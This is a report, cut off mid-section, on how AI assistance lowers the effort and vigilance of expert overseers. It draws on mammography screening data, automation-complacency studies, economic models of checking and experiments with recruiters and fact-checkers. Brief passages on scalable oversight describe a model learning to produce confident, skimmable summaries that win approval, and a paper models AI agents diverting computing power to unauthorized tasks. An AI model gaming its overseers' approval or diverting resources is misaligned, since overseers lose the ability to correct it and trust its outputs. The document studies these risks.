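# How AI assistance can reduce the effort and vigilance of expert human overseers

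## What checking AI work requires of an expert

In human oversight of AI, a person called the overseer checks what an AI system produces and corrects or rejects it when it is wrong. Hospitals and universities use such checks, and the European Union's AI Act requires them for high-risk systems. Overseers are usually experts in the task, and they increasingly work with an AI's help, which may change how closely they check. Research on this began with factories and cockpits and has since spread to medicine and to AI safety, where researchers want people to supervise systems that are in some ways more capable than their overseers.

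In Germany's breast cancer screening program, for example, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms independently, and if either sees something suspicious, a consensus conference decides whether to recall her for more tests. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, followed 461,818 women at 12 sites, where 119 radiologists could choose for each examination whether to use a viewer with AI support. The AI put a "normal" tag on the examinations it scored as least suspicious, 59 percent of those in the AI group, and radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before opening the images. For the 1.5 percent it scored as most suspicious, the viewer showed an alert only after the radiologist had judged the examination to be clear. The alert marked the suspicious region, and the radiologist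 then had to keep or change the verdict.

Radiologists spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds on those it left unlabelled and 99 seconds on those it had scored as highly suspicious. They saw the AI's alert 2,233 times and changed their verdict 1,077 times, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The pairs of readers also sent 8,032 normal-tagged examinations to the consensus conference, and 20 of those women had cancer. For most women in the AI group, only one of the two readers was using the AI viewer, so some of these referrals came from a radiologist who had never seen the tag. After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it.

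For the 16-second reading to be a full check, the radiologist would have had to form a view from the images, look for evidence that could settle doubtful spots, compare the result with the AI's, and be willing to overrule the AI if the two conflicted. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* (Vaishya and Vaish, 2026), an editorial about training surgeons, contrasts this sequence with a shorter one in which the AI's recommendation comes first and the doctor merely verifies and accepts it. The German viewer used both sequences, showing the normal tag before the radiologist had reached a verdict and the alert afterward. This report calls the arrangement used for the alert "judging first", and researchers class it as a form of cognitive forcing.

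An expert's willingness to overrule an AI depends on the job as well as the person. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) lists four conditions for an effective overseer, taken from earlier work: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognize a problem, control over one's own conduct (which an exhausted overseer lacks) and the intention to do the job properly. In the paper's workshops, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

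Overseeing AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, requires still more of an expert. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the overseer has to follow a changing plan, remember what the agent has already done and foresee the consequences of each action that needs approval, while also trying to do their own work.

All of these jobs demand effort and vigilance. Effort is the time, information search and thought that an overseer puts into one item. Vigilance is the readiness to notice a rare error over a long run of items. Errors were very rare in the German study. Readers found those 20 cancers among 154,891 normal-tagged examinations in the AI group, or about one in 7,700. At the mean reading time of 39 seconds for such an examination, a radiologist would read for about 84 hours on average between finds.

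### Where the worry comes from

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on this problem, is about industrial plants and flight decks. Engineers automate a task because they think the human operator is unreliable, then leave the same operator to monitor the automation and take over when it fails. Citing laboratory studies of vigilance, Bainbridge reports that even highly motivated people can effectively monitor a display for only about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because they can copy down readings without taking them in.

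Taking over is also hard, because manual skill fades without use and an operator who has not been running the plant lacks a feel for its current state. Manual operators would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that feel. Bainbridge also argued that if a computer makes decisions because human judgment is not good enough to make them, the human monitor cannot tell which of those decisions to accept, and so has "an impossible task". She suggested that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get so little practice.

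Some of this does not apply to the radiologist, whose images don't change and who can take a little more time to look again. The point about the impossible task applies more strongly when the overseer could not have judged the answer without help.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch the malfunctions it missed. The routine's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability were substantially worse than the others at catching the missed malfunctions. This is automation complacency, which means monitoring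 a usually reliable machine less closely than the task requires. It disappeared when monitoring was the only task, so the participants were evidently able to spot the failures but gave their attention to other work when they had it.

Automation bias is the related failure in decisions. It means accepting a wrong machine recommendation, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report to NASA's Ames Research Center, calls the former a commission error and the latter an omission error, and measured both. Eighty students flew simulated missions in which they had to respond to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and said what to do. They knew that the aid was fallible and that the gauges and map were always right. On six events the aid gave no announcement, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44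 of the six, while students without any aid missed 0.18 of the same six. On six other occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on the unannounced events as 65 percent, but its own average implies 59.)

The aid still improved overall accuracy in that experiment. Students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it, because it helped on the many events where it was right. A net gain can hide a new type of error, and whether the aid is worth using depends on how serious the missed events are.

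In a second experiment with 144 students, Skitka tried several remedies. Adding a second crew member, showing a "verify" prompt on the screen and telling participants that they must verify made no difference to either type of error. Teaching participants about automation bias reduced commission errors from 3.84 to 2.59 out of six but did not change omission errors. Students in a laboratory are weak evidence about professionals, but *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010), a review of this research, found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. The review treats the two as overlapping results of where people direct their attention. It concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that training or instructions do not prevent automation bias.

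### Two meanings of crowding out

Researchers use "crowding out" for two things. In effort crowd-out, people put in less effort because they receive AI help. An overseer who expects the AI to be right may reasonably decide that another minute of checking is not worthwhile, and may still enjoy the job as much as ever. In motivation crowding-out, payment or monitoring reduces a person's inner motivation, which can happen without AI.

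The distinction between reduced effort and reduced intrinsic motivation matters because an employer who tries to correct the first may cause the second. Suppose a hospital notices that its radiologists are skimming scans tagged as normal, and starts to log their reading times and pay a bonus for each error they catch. This could restore their effort, but it could also lead them to do for the bonus what they used to do out of professional pride. Faas and colleagues draw here on self-determination theory, which holds that people are intrinsically motivated when their work satisfies needs for autonomy, competence and connection to others. Close monitoring plausibly reduces autonomy, though how much this matters for overseers of AI is an empirical question.

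### How researchers measure effort

No instrument records effort directly, so researchers use stand-ins, and each of them can mislead.

Reading time is the easiest measure of effort to collect. In the German study, radiologists spent less time on examinations the AI tagged as normal. They may have relaxed because of the tag, but the AI also gave it to the easiest examinations, which they would presumably have read faster anyway. Eisemann and colleagues could not time the group without AI, so there are no unassisted reading times for comparison. Some radiologists also read the normal-tagged examinations in the AI viewer and switched to other software for the rest, so the times for untagged examinations come from a selected subset.

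Even a real drop in reading time may be a sensible saving. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened under selective automation, in which the AI decides the cases it is confident about and people read only the others. If nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations, the cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, compared with 17.6 percent higher in the actual AI group, and recalls would have fallen by 15 percent. By this calculation, the quick readings added very little. But it counts only cancers that somebody found. If radiologists reading quickly missed cancers that the AI had also missed, those will show up only in later years of follow-up.

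A closer measure is information search, meaning the clicks a person makes, the sources they open, and the parts of an image they look at. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search in Screening Mammography* (Gommers et al., 2025) tracked radiologists' eyes and found that with AI support they looked longer at suspicious areas, looked less at the rest of the breast, and were more accurate. In a pilot study of chest X-rays, *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, readers took longer and looked over more of the lungs when a computer aid marked the images. So AI marks can narrow a search or widen it. A narrower search is most dangerous when the AI has marked the wrong place, and an average over all cases can hide this danger.

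When an AI is usually right, an overseer's rate of agreement with it is a poor measure of how carefully they check its work. Suppose an AI is right on 95 items out of 100. An overseer who checks everything and catches every error will accept 95 of its answers, and one who approves everything unread will accept 100. The difference is much clearer on the five wrong answers alone, where the first overseer accepts none and the second accepts all.

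Many experiments plant wrong advice and count how often people follow it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes one by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The suggestions were all correct for the first ten cases, to build trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Employers can similarly place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among the real items to test and motivate overseers. However, an overseer of a good system would encounter errors far less often than 12 times in 40 cases, and people may well behave differently when errors are that common. In 1983, Bainbridge warned of a related problem, that operators would stop trusting a system if someone artificially raised its failure rate to keep them alert.

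An overseer who follows wrong advice may still have checked it. Deference means adopting the AI's choice for any reason. One overseer may defer after reading the AI's argument closely and being persuaded by it, even though it is wrong or one-sided, while another may defer without reading it. Both reach the same verdict, so only a record of what each person looked at, or a test of what they remember, can help distinguish them. More effort would help the overseer who did not read the argument, but it might not help the one who was persuaded.

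Asking people how hard they tried is easy but unreliable. In Skitka's first experiment, students with an automated aid reported the same effort as those without one, but missed over 13 times as many of the events the aid did not announce.

To detect declining vigilance outside the laboratory, Mitchell and colleagues suggest watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same, overseers who disagree with the AI less and less, and overseers who stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. They also point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and is subject to Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people have a reason to aim for it. For example, overseers who know that their employer logs review time can leave the window open while they do something else.

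### Why scalable oversight needs judges who try

Scalable oversight methods let people supervise AI, usually with AI help, on tasks too hard or too numerous to judge unaided. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes the aim as turning supervision of hard problems into supervision of problems that people can handle. A human judge gives a verdict that is used to train or approve the AI, with help from, for instance, a critic (an AI that points out flaws in another AI's output) or two AIs that debate each other. These methods are meant to make judging easier, but the judge must still read the criticism and think about it, and the AI help that makes the task possible also gives the judge a reason to put in less effort. AISI's research agenda *Cognitive Science* lists limited attention and systematic biases among the ways human judges can introduce systematic error into the training signal.

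An overseer who approves a bad mammogram reading harms one patient, but when an overseer's verdicts train a model, the damage can spread, because training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever won approval. Mitchell and colleagues describe how this could become a loop. Tired overseers would approve confident summaries that are easy to skim, developers would count the approvals as success, and the next version of the system would produce more such summaries, which would be even harder to check properly.

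## Why a more accurate AI can make checking seem not worth the effort

Economists have modelled how an overseer may choose to check less because the AI is usually right, and how a more accurate AI can therefore lead to more errors in the final decisions. These models also help distinguish skipped checks that do harm from those that sensibly save effort.

### A recruiter who can pay to learn the truth

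In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who has to hire or reject a job candidate, and tests the model's predictions on professional recruiters. In the model, the candidate is either good or bad, and before getting any advice, the recruiter thinks the candidate is good with probability p.

An AI then sends a signal s between 0 and 1. The AI's precision, a, sets how strongly good candidates tend to get high signals and bad candidates low ones. The signal has density a·s^(a−1) for a good candidate and a·(1−s)^(a−1) for a bad one. If a = 1, every signal is equally likely for both, so the AI is useless. As a grows, the signals concentrate near 1 for good candidates and near 0 for bad ones.

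The recruiter combines the signal s with the prior using Bayes' rule. If the prior is 50 percent, the probability that the candidate is good becomes s^(a−1) / (s^(a−1) + (1−s)^(a−1)). A signal of 0.7 gives a probability of 70 percent if a = 2 and 84 percent if a = 3.

The recruiter can follow the AI without effort or spend effort C, which is less than 1/2, to learn the truth. A correct decision is worth 1, so checking yields 1 − C for certain, while following the AI yields an expected payoff equal to the probability that its verdict is right. The recruiter therefore checks only when the probability that the candidate is good lies between C and 1 − C. If C = 0.2, the signal of 0.7 leads to a check when a = 2 but not when a = 3, because the more precise AI makes the same signal convincing enough to act on without checking.

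Dell'Acqua's main theorem is that a more precise AI can make the joint decisions of human and AI less accurate. In the proof, the recruiter is always right at both extremes, checking every candidate when the AI is useless and none when it is perfect. Anywhere in between, some of the AI's signals are convincing but wrong, so joint accuracy has to fall before it recovers as the AI improves.

How far it falls depends on p and C. With a prior of 50 percent and C = 0.2, the recruiter rejects a candidate unchecked when the signal is below a cutoff t and, by symmetry, hires unchecked when it is above 1 − t. The checking rule gives t/(1−t) = (C/(1−C))^(1/(a−1)). A good candidate gets a signal below t with probability t^a, and a bad candidate gets one above 1 − t with the same probability, so the joint error rate is t^a. The recruiter checks a share (1−t)^a − t^a of all candidates. An AI deciding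 alone would be right with probability 1 − (1/2)^a.

| Precision a | AI alone is right | Recruiter checks | Errors among unchecked decisions | Errors among all decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 65% | 90% | 14% | 1.4% |
| 2 | 75% | 60% | 10% | 4.0% |
| 2.5 | 82% | 39% | 7% | 4.3% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 26% | 5% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 97% | 6% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Errors among all decisions rise and then fall because they are the product of the share of decisions that go unchecked, which grows as the AI improves, and the error rate among those decisions, which falls. When the AI's accuracy rises from 65 to 75 percent, the unchecked share quadruples, from 10 to 40 percent, while the error rate within it falls only from 14 to 10 percent. Later, few decisions are still checked, so the unchecked share has less room to grow. Between the last two rows it grows by about a quarter, while the error rate within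 it falls by almost three quarters. Errors among all decisions peak at about 4.4 percent, where the AI alone is right about 80 percent of the time.

In every row the recruiter and the AI together still make far fewer errors than the AI alone would. The recruiter is also better off with each improvement in the AI. The value of correct decisions minus the effort spent is 0.81 in the first row, 0.84 in the second and 0.98 in the last. So if the employer weighs errors against effort as the recruiter does, the saved effort is worth the additional errors.

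### How much depends on the assumptions

In the model, checking always finds the truth, so a recruiter who has a useless AI and relies on checking makes perfect decisions. Dell'Acqua notes that if checking were imperfect, accuracy would follow a J shape as the AI improved, first dipping and then rising above its starting point. Suppose that a check gives the right answer 90 percent of the time and the effort of checking is still set at 0.2. Without an AI, the recruiter is wrong about 10 percent of candidates. With an AI that is right 69 percent of the time, the recruiter and AI together are wrong about almost 14 percent. Their error rate falls below that of the recruiter alone once the AI is right more than about 83 percent of the time, and it is about 2 percent with the most precise AI in the table.

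This recruiter follows the AI as soon as it makes a verdict more than 70 percent likely, even though checking would give the right verdict 90 percent of the time. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) derives the same behavior from a simpler choice between accepting an AI's answer and solving the problem oneself. People who know exactly how accurate they and the AI are may still accept the AI's less accurate answer, because the gain in accuracy is not worth the effort of solving the problem themselves.

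Dell'Acqua's proof also assumes that a recruiter without AI would check everyone. This is true only if the prior lies between C and 1 − C. Suppose only 5 percent of candidates are good and C is still 0.2. An unaided recruiter would then reject everyone without checking and be wrong about 5 percent of them. With an AI of a = 2, the recruiter would check about 4 percent of candidates, and errors would fall to 3.4 percent. Here the AI raises both effort and accuracy, much as the alert in the German screening study made radiologists look again at images they had already judged clear.

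*Human and Machine* (Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, 2024) models people with limited cognitive capacity and reaches a more favorable conclusion than Dell'Acqua. According to ESMT Berlin's press release on the research, *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human’s workload, too* (2023), machine input always improves the accuracy of decisions in the model but often makes people think harder. So a dip in accuracy is possible for a rational overseer but not inevitable.

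The last assumption is that the recruiter cares only about being right and saving effort, and minds both types of mistake equally. Doubling the value of a correct decision has the same effect on behavior as halving C. When a = 2, this doubling would raise the share of candidates checked from 60 to 80 percent and cut joint errors from 4 percent to 1 percent. A modest change in the overseer's stakes can therefore matter more than a large change in the AI.

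An experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) gives some direct support to the basic prediction that people check less when the AI looks sure. Participants reduced their effort when the AI's prediction was confident. But they also gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own information.

### When distrust helps

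Dell'Acqua's other theorem is that underrating the AI makes joint decisions more accurate. A recruiter who thinks the AI is less precise than it is finds its signals less convincing, and so checks more candidates. If the true precision is 3 but the recruiter believes it is 2, the recruiter checks 50 percent of candidates instead of 26 percent, and joint errors fall from 3.7 to 0.8 percent. The recruiter is worse off, however, because the additional effort outweighs the benefit to them of avoiding those errors.

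The theorem holds because each additional check gives the correct answer, so distrusting the AI can never replace a right answer with a wrong one. Dell'Acqua points out that this excludes overconfident people who are less accurate than the AI.

Suppose that the effort of a check is set at only 0.05, but a check gives the right answer just 75 percent of the time, while the AI alone is right 87.5 percent of the time. If the recruiter correctly estimates the AI's accuracy, they check only the 16 percent of candidates for whom the AI's confidence is lowest, and joint errors are 10.2 percent. This is better than the AI's own 12.5 percent, so even a less accurate expert can help by checking the AI's doubtful cases. If the recruiter instead believes that the AI is right only 65 percent of the time, they check 60 percent of candidates, nearly four times as many, and joint errors rise to 15.4 percent,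 which is worse than the AI alone.

People sometimes override AI advice that is more accurate than their own judgment. In an experiment in *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), one treatment made participants 4.5 percentage points less likely to follow AI recommendations that they knew to be 85 percent accurate. The answers they gave instead were right only about 25 percent of the time. Trying harder did little to improve answers on this task.

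Apart from its effect on checking, distrust can also help by offsetting a tendency to count shared evidence twice. When a recruiter and an AI both rely on the same line of a résumé, their judgments are not independent, but people tend to treat them as if they were. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Bennouna, 2026) shows that giving the AI too little weight can offset this mistake, so the best level of trust depends on how much the two sources of evidence overlap. In data from ChatBench, AI assistance raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, although people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting their trust would have added about 2.6 points for users of GPT-4o and almost nothing for users of the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. These gains are small, and it would be poor advice to tell overseers in general to trust AI more or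 to trust it less.

### What a check is worth to the overseer and to everyone else

Dell'Acqua's model counts only the recruiter's interests, but patients, customers and employers often have more at stake in an error than the person who could have caught it. Suppose an AI is wrong on a fraction e of items, a check finds an existing error with probability d, and each check takes effort c. The overseer will check when e·d·b > c, where b is the value to them of catching an error. The check is worthwhile for society when e·d·L > c, where L is the harm to society from an uncaught error.

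For example, suppose a check takes a dollar's worth of effort and catches half of all errors. Catching an error is worth 20 dollars to the overseer, while missing one costs society 1,000 dollars. The overseer will stop checking when the AI's error rate falls below 10 percent, although checking is worthwhile for society until the rate falls below 0.2 percent. Between these two rates, the overseer's decision to stop is reasonable but harms society. Below 0.2 percent, checking isn't worth the effort for either.

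A small improvement in the AI can therefore cause a sudden rise in the share of items that end up wrong. When the AI's error rate is 11 percent, the overseer checks its work and catches half the errors, so 5.5 percent of items end up wrong. If the error rate falls to 9 percent, the overseer stops checking and 9 percent of items end up wrong.

The overseer's condition also shows why paying people for accuracy is expensive. As e falls, b must rise in proportion to 1/e to keep them checking. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves that expected pay must grow at least this fast under any payment that depends linearly on correct answers.

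Both conditions leave out false alarms. If a check also turns a right answer into a wrong one with probability f, it improves accuracy only when e·d > (1−e)·f. If the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time and the checker catches 60 percent of its errors, f must stay below about 3 percent. As the AI improves, an overseer has to be more careful about overruling it, and a checker whose skill stays the same may begin to reduce accuracy.

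*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) includes the difference in stakes in a fuller model, where a worker can do a task by hand, delegate it to an AI without checking the result, or delegate it and check. In the main example, the worker succeeds 75 percent of the time by hand and the AI 65 percent. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution, which counts only 30 percent of the worker's effort as a loss to itself.

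With these figures, a worker who cannot spot the AI's errors would save 1 unit of effort by handing the task to the AI but lose 1.4 units in expected success, so the worker does it by hand. If the AI improves to 70 percent, the expected loss shrinks to 0.7 units and the worker hands the task over. The institution then loses 1.3 units in expected success and recovers only 0.3 in saved effort, so the AI's improvement leaves it worse off even though nobody has made a mistake in reasoning.

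Workers who are good at spotting errors have more reason to check, and the institution gains from giving them the AI. Huang and colleagues conclude that AI widens the gap between strong and weak verifiers. If workers overestimate the AI, more of them hand it tasks they should have done themselves.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data using a single clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases, and the AI did so in 14. With the AI's output, the clinician matched the experts in 15 cases and took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues use the model to estimate that this clinician detected only about 9 percent of the AI's errors. These results are what one would expect from someone who checks quickly and finds little, although a difference of two cases is no evidence that the AI made the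 clinician worse.

The same difference in stakes can arise between a company and the public. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, assume that each company bears only part of the harm from its unchecked AI and that its checking also produces tools and precedents that other companies can use. In their model, companies check too little whenever they bear less than the full harm, and their checking falls to zero as their share of the harm does. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, argue that more accurate AI advice can eventually leave society worse off by discouraging human effort that also produces general knowledge other people rely on.

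One remedy is to make the overseer bear the full loss. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, prove that if an employee's expected fine for approving a defect equals the damage the defect causes, the level of checking that is best for the employee is also best for society. Their theorem assumes that the employer can collect the fine. In the example above, an employer who audits one item in 20 would have to fine the employee $20,000 for each error found, which many employees could not pay.

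In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, Pinter (2026) finds that more checking does not necessarily raise social welfare, either. The paper models companies that pay for verification to stop AI agents from diverting computing power to unauthorized tasks. When every company spends more on verification, wages rise and useful AI work becomes less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. In the model, moving a little money from AI capacity to verification can still raise welfare.

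### Who should have the final say

An organization can also influence a person's effort by choosing who decides. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an organization where a person and an AI each look for a good project. The AI finds one with probability E at no additional cost, and the person is more likely to find one the more effort they make. Whichever has authority chooses their own project if they found one, and otherwise accepts what the other found.

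When the AI has authority, the person's work matters only if the AI finds nothing, so the reward for effort shrinks as E rises. A person with authority can always act on their own findings, so they try at least as hard as one without it. But they will also put in less effort if the AI's choice would suit them almost as well as their own. In this model, AI quality and human effort are substitutes, meaning that more of one leads to less of the other.

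In one worked case, the AI has authority, the burden of effort rises with the square of effort, and the organization values the person's favorite project as much as its own. If E is the probability that the AI succeeds, the organization's payoff is 1 − E + E², as a share of the best possible payoff. The payoff is 1 with no AI, because the person searches hard enough to succeed every time. It drops to 0.75 when the AI succeeds half the time and returns to 1 when the AI is perfect. The model produces the same dip as Dell'Acqua's without the hidden signals or the burden of checking.

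Giving the person authority can reduce the loss. Suppose that the AI succeeds half the time and that its choice is worth only half as much to the person as their own favorite. With the AI in charge, the person succeeds half the time and the organization gets 0.75. With the person in charge, they succeed three quarters of the time and the organization gets 0.875. However, if the person's favorite project were worth only half as much to the organization as its own, the AI should be in charge, with a payoff of 0.625 compared with 0.5. (These figures come from the paper's general payoffs. Its shortcut formula for the same choice inverts the ratio of the two effort levels, and would wrongly favor the AI in the first case.)

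Athey and colleagues also show that an organization may prefer a worse AI than the best available, so that people keep putting in effort. If people have the final say, the organization may even prefer an AI whose choices they dislike, which Athey and colleagues call "antagonistic AI". Using a worse AI in a hospital would mean worse answers on every item the staff still failed to check. Most overseers of AI already have the final say, and in this model their effort still falls as the AI improves, unless its choices are worth nothing to them.

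## Experiments that varied the AI's advice and measured effort

Testing whether a better AI makes people check less requires varying the AI's advice and recording what people do with it. Few experiments have done both. In the best known, recruiters received advice from AIs of different accuracy. In a larger one, lay fact-checkers either saw an AI's assessments or did not. In both experiments, people put in less effort with some kinds of advice than with others, but those with AI help did not, on average, make worse decisions than those without it.

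### Recruiters with a better or a worse AI

Dell'Acqua tested the model of the recruiter on 181 professional recruiters from a freelance platform, who charged an average of $40.25 an hour and had at least a year's experience. Each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job and decided whom to interview, based only on each candidate's likely math ability. Accurate recruiters earned a bonus of up to $20.

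Dell'Acqua built the applications from the records of people who had taken an OECD test of adult skills, so he knew every candidate's true math score. Recruiters saw a name and several buttons, each of which opened part of the résumé. The website logged their clicks and the time they spent on each application.

Dell'Acqua randomly assigned each recruiter to one of four groups. One group had no AI, and another had a "perfect" AI that reported whether the true score was high enough. The other two groups used prediction programs that software engineers had written for an earlier study. The better program was right about roughly 85 percent of candidates and the worse one about roughly 75 percent. Recruiters read in their instructions how accurate their AI was. They then practiced on 12 applications with feedback, eight of them with the AI's help, before the 32 that counted. Dell'Acqua excluded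 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

The table's figures for the groups with AI are the averages of the group without AI plus the effects that Dell'Acqua estimated. The score in the last column runs from 1 to 10 and combines the decision with the recruiter's stated confidence, so a confident mistake scores lowest.

| Group | Agreed with the AI | Seconds per application | Clicks per application | Correct decisions | Score |
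|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | n/a | 20.2 | 8.1 | 72.3% | 7.08 |
| Worse AI (75%) | 53% | 30.2 | 8.7 | 75.4% | 7.37 |
| Better AI (85%) | 74% | 18.8 | 8.2 | 74.4% | 7.16 |
| Perfect AI | 85% | 18.8 | 8.1 | 84.8% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application than those with the better AI, a difference far too large to be chance. But recruiters with the better AI clicked just as often as those with no AI and spent only 1.4 seconds less on each application, which could easily be chance. So the gap between the two AI groups came mostly from the worse AI raising effort compared with working alone.

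Dell'Acqua's model does not predict this, because in the model people try hardest when they have no AI. One explanation is that a doubtful recommendation takes time to think about, since a recruiter who disagrees with it has to decide whose judgment to trust. The click data fit this explanation, because with the worse AI time rose by half but clicks rose by only 8 percent, so most of the additional time probably went into something other than opening more of the résumé. Recruiters also had time to spare, since all 44 applications would take about 15 minutes at 20 seconds each and they were paid for an hour.

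The evidence is borderline at best for this experiment's best-known claim, that recruiters made better decisions with the worse AI. They were correct one percentage point more often with it, but a gap that large would arise by chance about half the time if the two AIs were equally helpful. The evidence is stronger on the 10-point score, with a p-value of 0.06, or 0.05 after more statistical adjustment. Dell'Acqua also estimates that following the AI more often lowered recruiters' scores, but this analysis essentially divides the gap in scores by the gap in how often recruiters agreed with the AI, so it adds no independent evidence. Dell'Acqua writes that recruiters learned to work better with the worse AI, but their lead over recruiters without AI did not grow, going from 3.3 points in the first half of the scored applications to 3.1 in the second.

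The agreement rates are harder to explain. Recruiters agreed with the worse AI on only 53 percent of candidates but decided 75 percent of them correctly. These figures imply that they overruled about 95 percent of its mistakes and 31 percent of its correct recommendations. With the better AI, they overruled about half of the mistakes and 22 percent of the correct recommendations. This difference would fit the idea that a worse AI keeps people alert, but the 95 percent figure is hard to believe, because recruiters working alone were wrong about 28 percent of candidates and the instructions described the AI's mistakes as close calls. Dell'Acqua does not report how often recruiters followed wrong recommendations, so the implied rates cannot be checked.

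According to Dell'Acqua, experienced recruiters drove these effects. Among the 113 recruiters with considerable hiring experience, those with the worse AI scored 0.29 points higher than those without AI. Among the other 49, the difference was 0.12 points. With the perfect AI, experienced recruiters were right about 84 percent of the time and the others about 87 percent. Any disagreement with a perfect AI is a mistake, so the experienced recruiters must have overruled it more often. These comparisons are weak because the 49 less experienced recruiters were split into four groups of about a dozen each, and the differences by experience could be due to chance.

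### Collins's critique

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different conclusion from the same results. He argues that employers should take recruiters off simple prediction tasks like this one instead of trying to make them pay attention. The better AI was right 85 percent of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74 percent of the time. Recruiters using the worse AI did no better than the 75 percent it achieved alone.

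The results for the perfect AI support this reading. Recruiters had been told it was right more than 99 percent of the time, but they still overruled it on 15 percent of candidates. On this task, misplaced distrust reduced accuracy far more than any inattention did.

Collins also points out that the instructions for the two imperfect AIs differed in wording as well as in the accuracy figure. They described the better AI as having performed "very well" with "a few" mistakes, and the worse one as having performed "well" with "some". Collins suspects that this wording mattered more than the numbers. Recruiters could not have learned much about the difference from the practice round, because in eight applications the better AI would make 1.2 mistakes on average and the worse AI two. So they were responding almost entirely to the descriptions. If the wording caused the effect, an employer could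 keep the better AI and describe it more cautiously.

Collins expects the difference in accuracy to disappear in a replication but is more optimistic about the differences in time and effort. There seems to be no direct replication or journal version so far. The HBS AI Institute at Harvard still cites the 2022 working paper in its summary of the research, *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?* Some popular accounts overstate the results. Ethan Mollick writes in *Co-Intelligence*, which Collins quotes, that recruiters with high-quality AI made worse decisions than recruiters with no AI, but in Dell'Acqua's results the recruiters with high-quality AI did slightly better.

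### Fact-checkers who saw a probability

Agarwal and colleagues recruited about 3,500 adults in the United States to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw a statement, a link to a Google search and a probability that the statement was true, estimated by GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment took place in 2024. The researchers adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, about 70 percent of the statements rated 70 percent likely to be true really were. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that rose with their accuracy.

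In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each and always saw the AI's assessment, x. The researchers used these answers to estimate V(x), the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing x. They compared V(x) with the accuracy of following the AI, which is x or 1 − x, whichever is larger.

When the AI gave a probability of 50 percent, people were right 62 percent of the time, so they contributed information. When it gave 81 percent, they were right about 79 percent of the time and would have done slightly better by following the AI. In general, people did better than the AI when its probability was between 33 and 69 percent and worse outside that range. Overall they were right 73.5 percent of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3 percent, because their gains on uncertain statements were roughly offset by their losses on the rest.

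V(x) can also be used to test whether hiding some of the AI's information, so that people keep trying, leads to better decisions. Suppose the AI's assessment is 60 percent for half the statements and 80 percent for the other half, and the designer could tell people "70 percent" for all of them. This vaguer advice would improve decisions only if accuracy at 70 percent were higher than the average of accuracy at 60 and at 80. That could happen if people stopped looking things up as soon as the AI sounded sure. In the experiment, V(x) was approximately convex, meaning that accuracy at a midpoint was no higher than the average of accuracy on either side. So when people made the decision, showing them the exact assessment was best.

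People did try less when they saw it. In the second stage, 2,000 new participants judged 40 statements each, eight under each of five arrangements. When the AI's assessment was hidden, they spent 48.3 seconds on a statement, reported using outside sources for 69 percent of statements and clicked the Google link for 42 percent. When they could see the assessment, the figures were 44.6 seconds, 63 percent and 37 percent. These are drops of 8, 9 and 11 percent. (The paper's text gives a range of 9 to 11 percent.)

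The drop came mostly when the AI was confident. Seeing an assessment above 75 percent saved people 7 seconds, but one between 25 and 75 percent saved them only 1 second. Unlike in the German screening study, the researchers could compare similar cases with and without the AI's assessment, so easier cases do not explain the difference.

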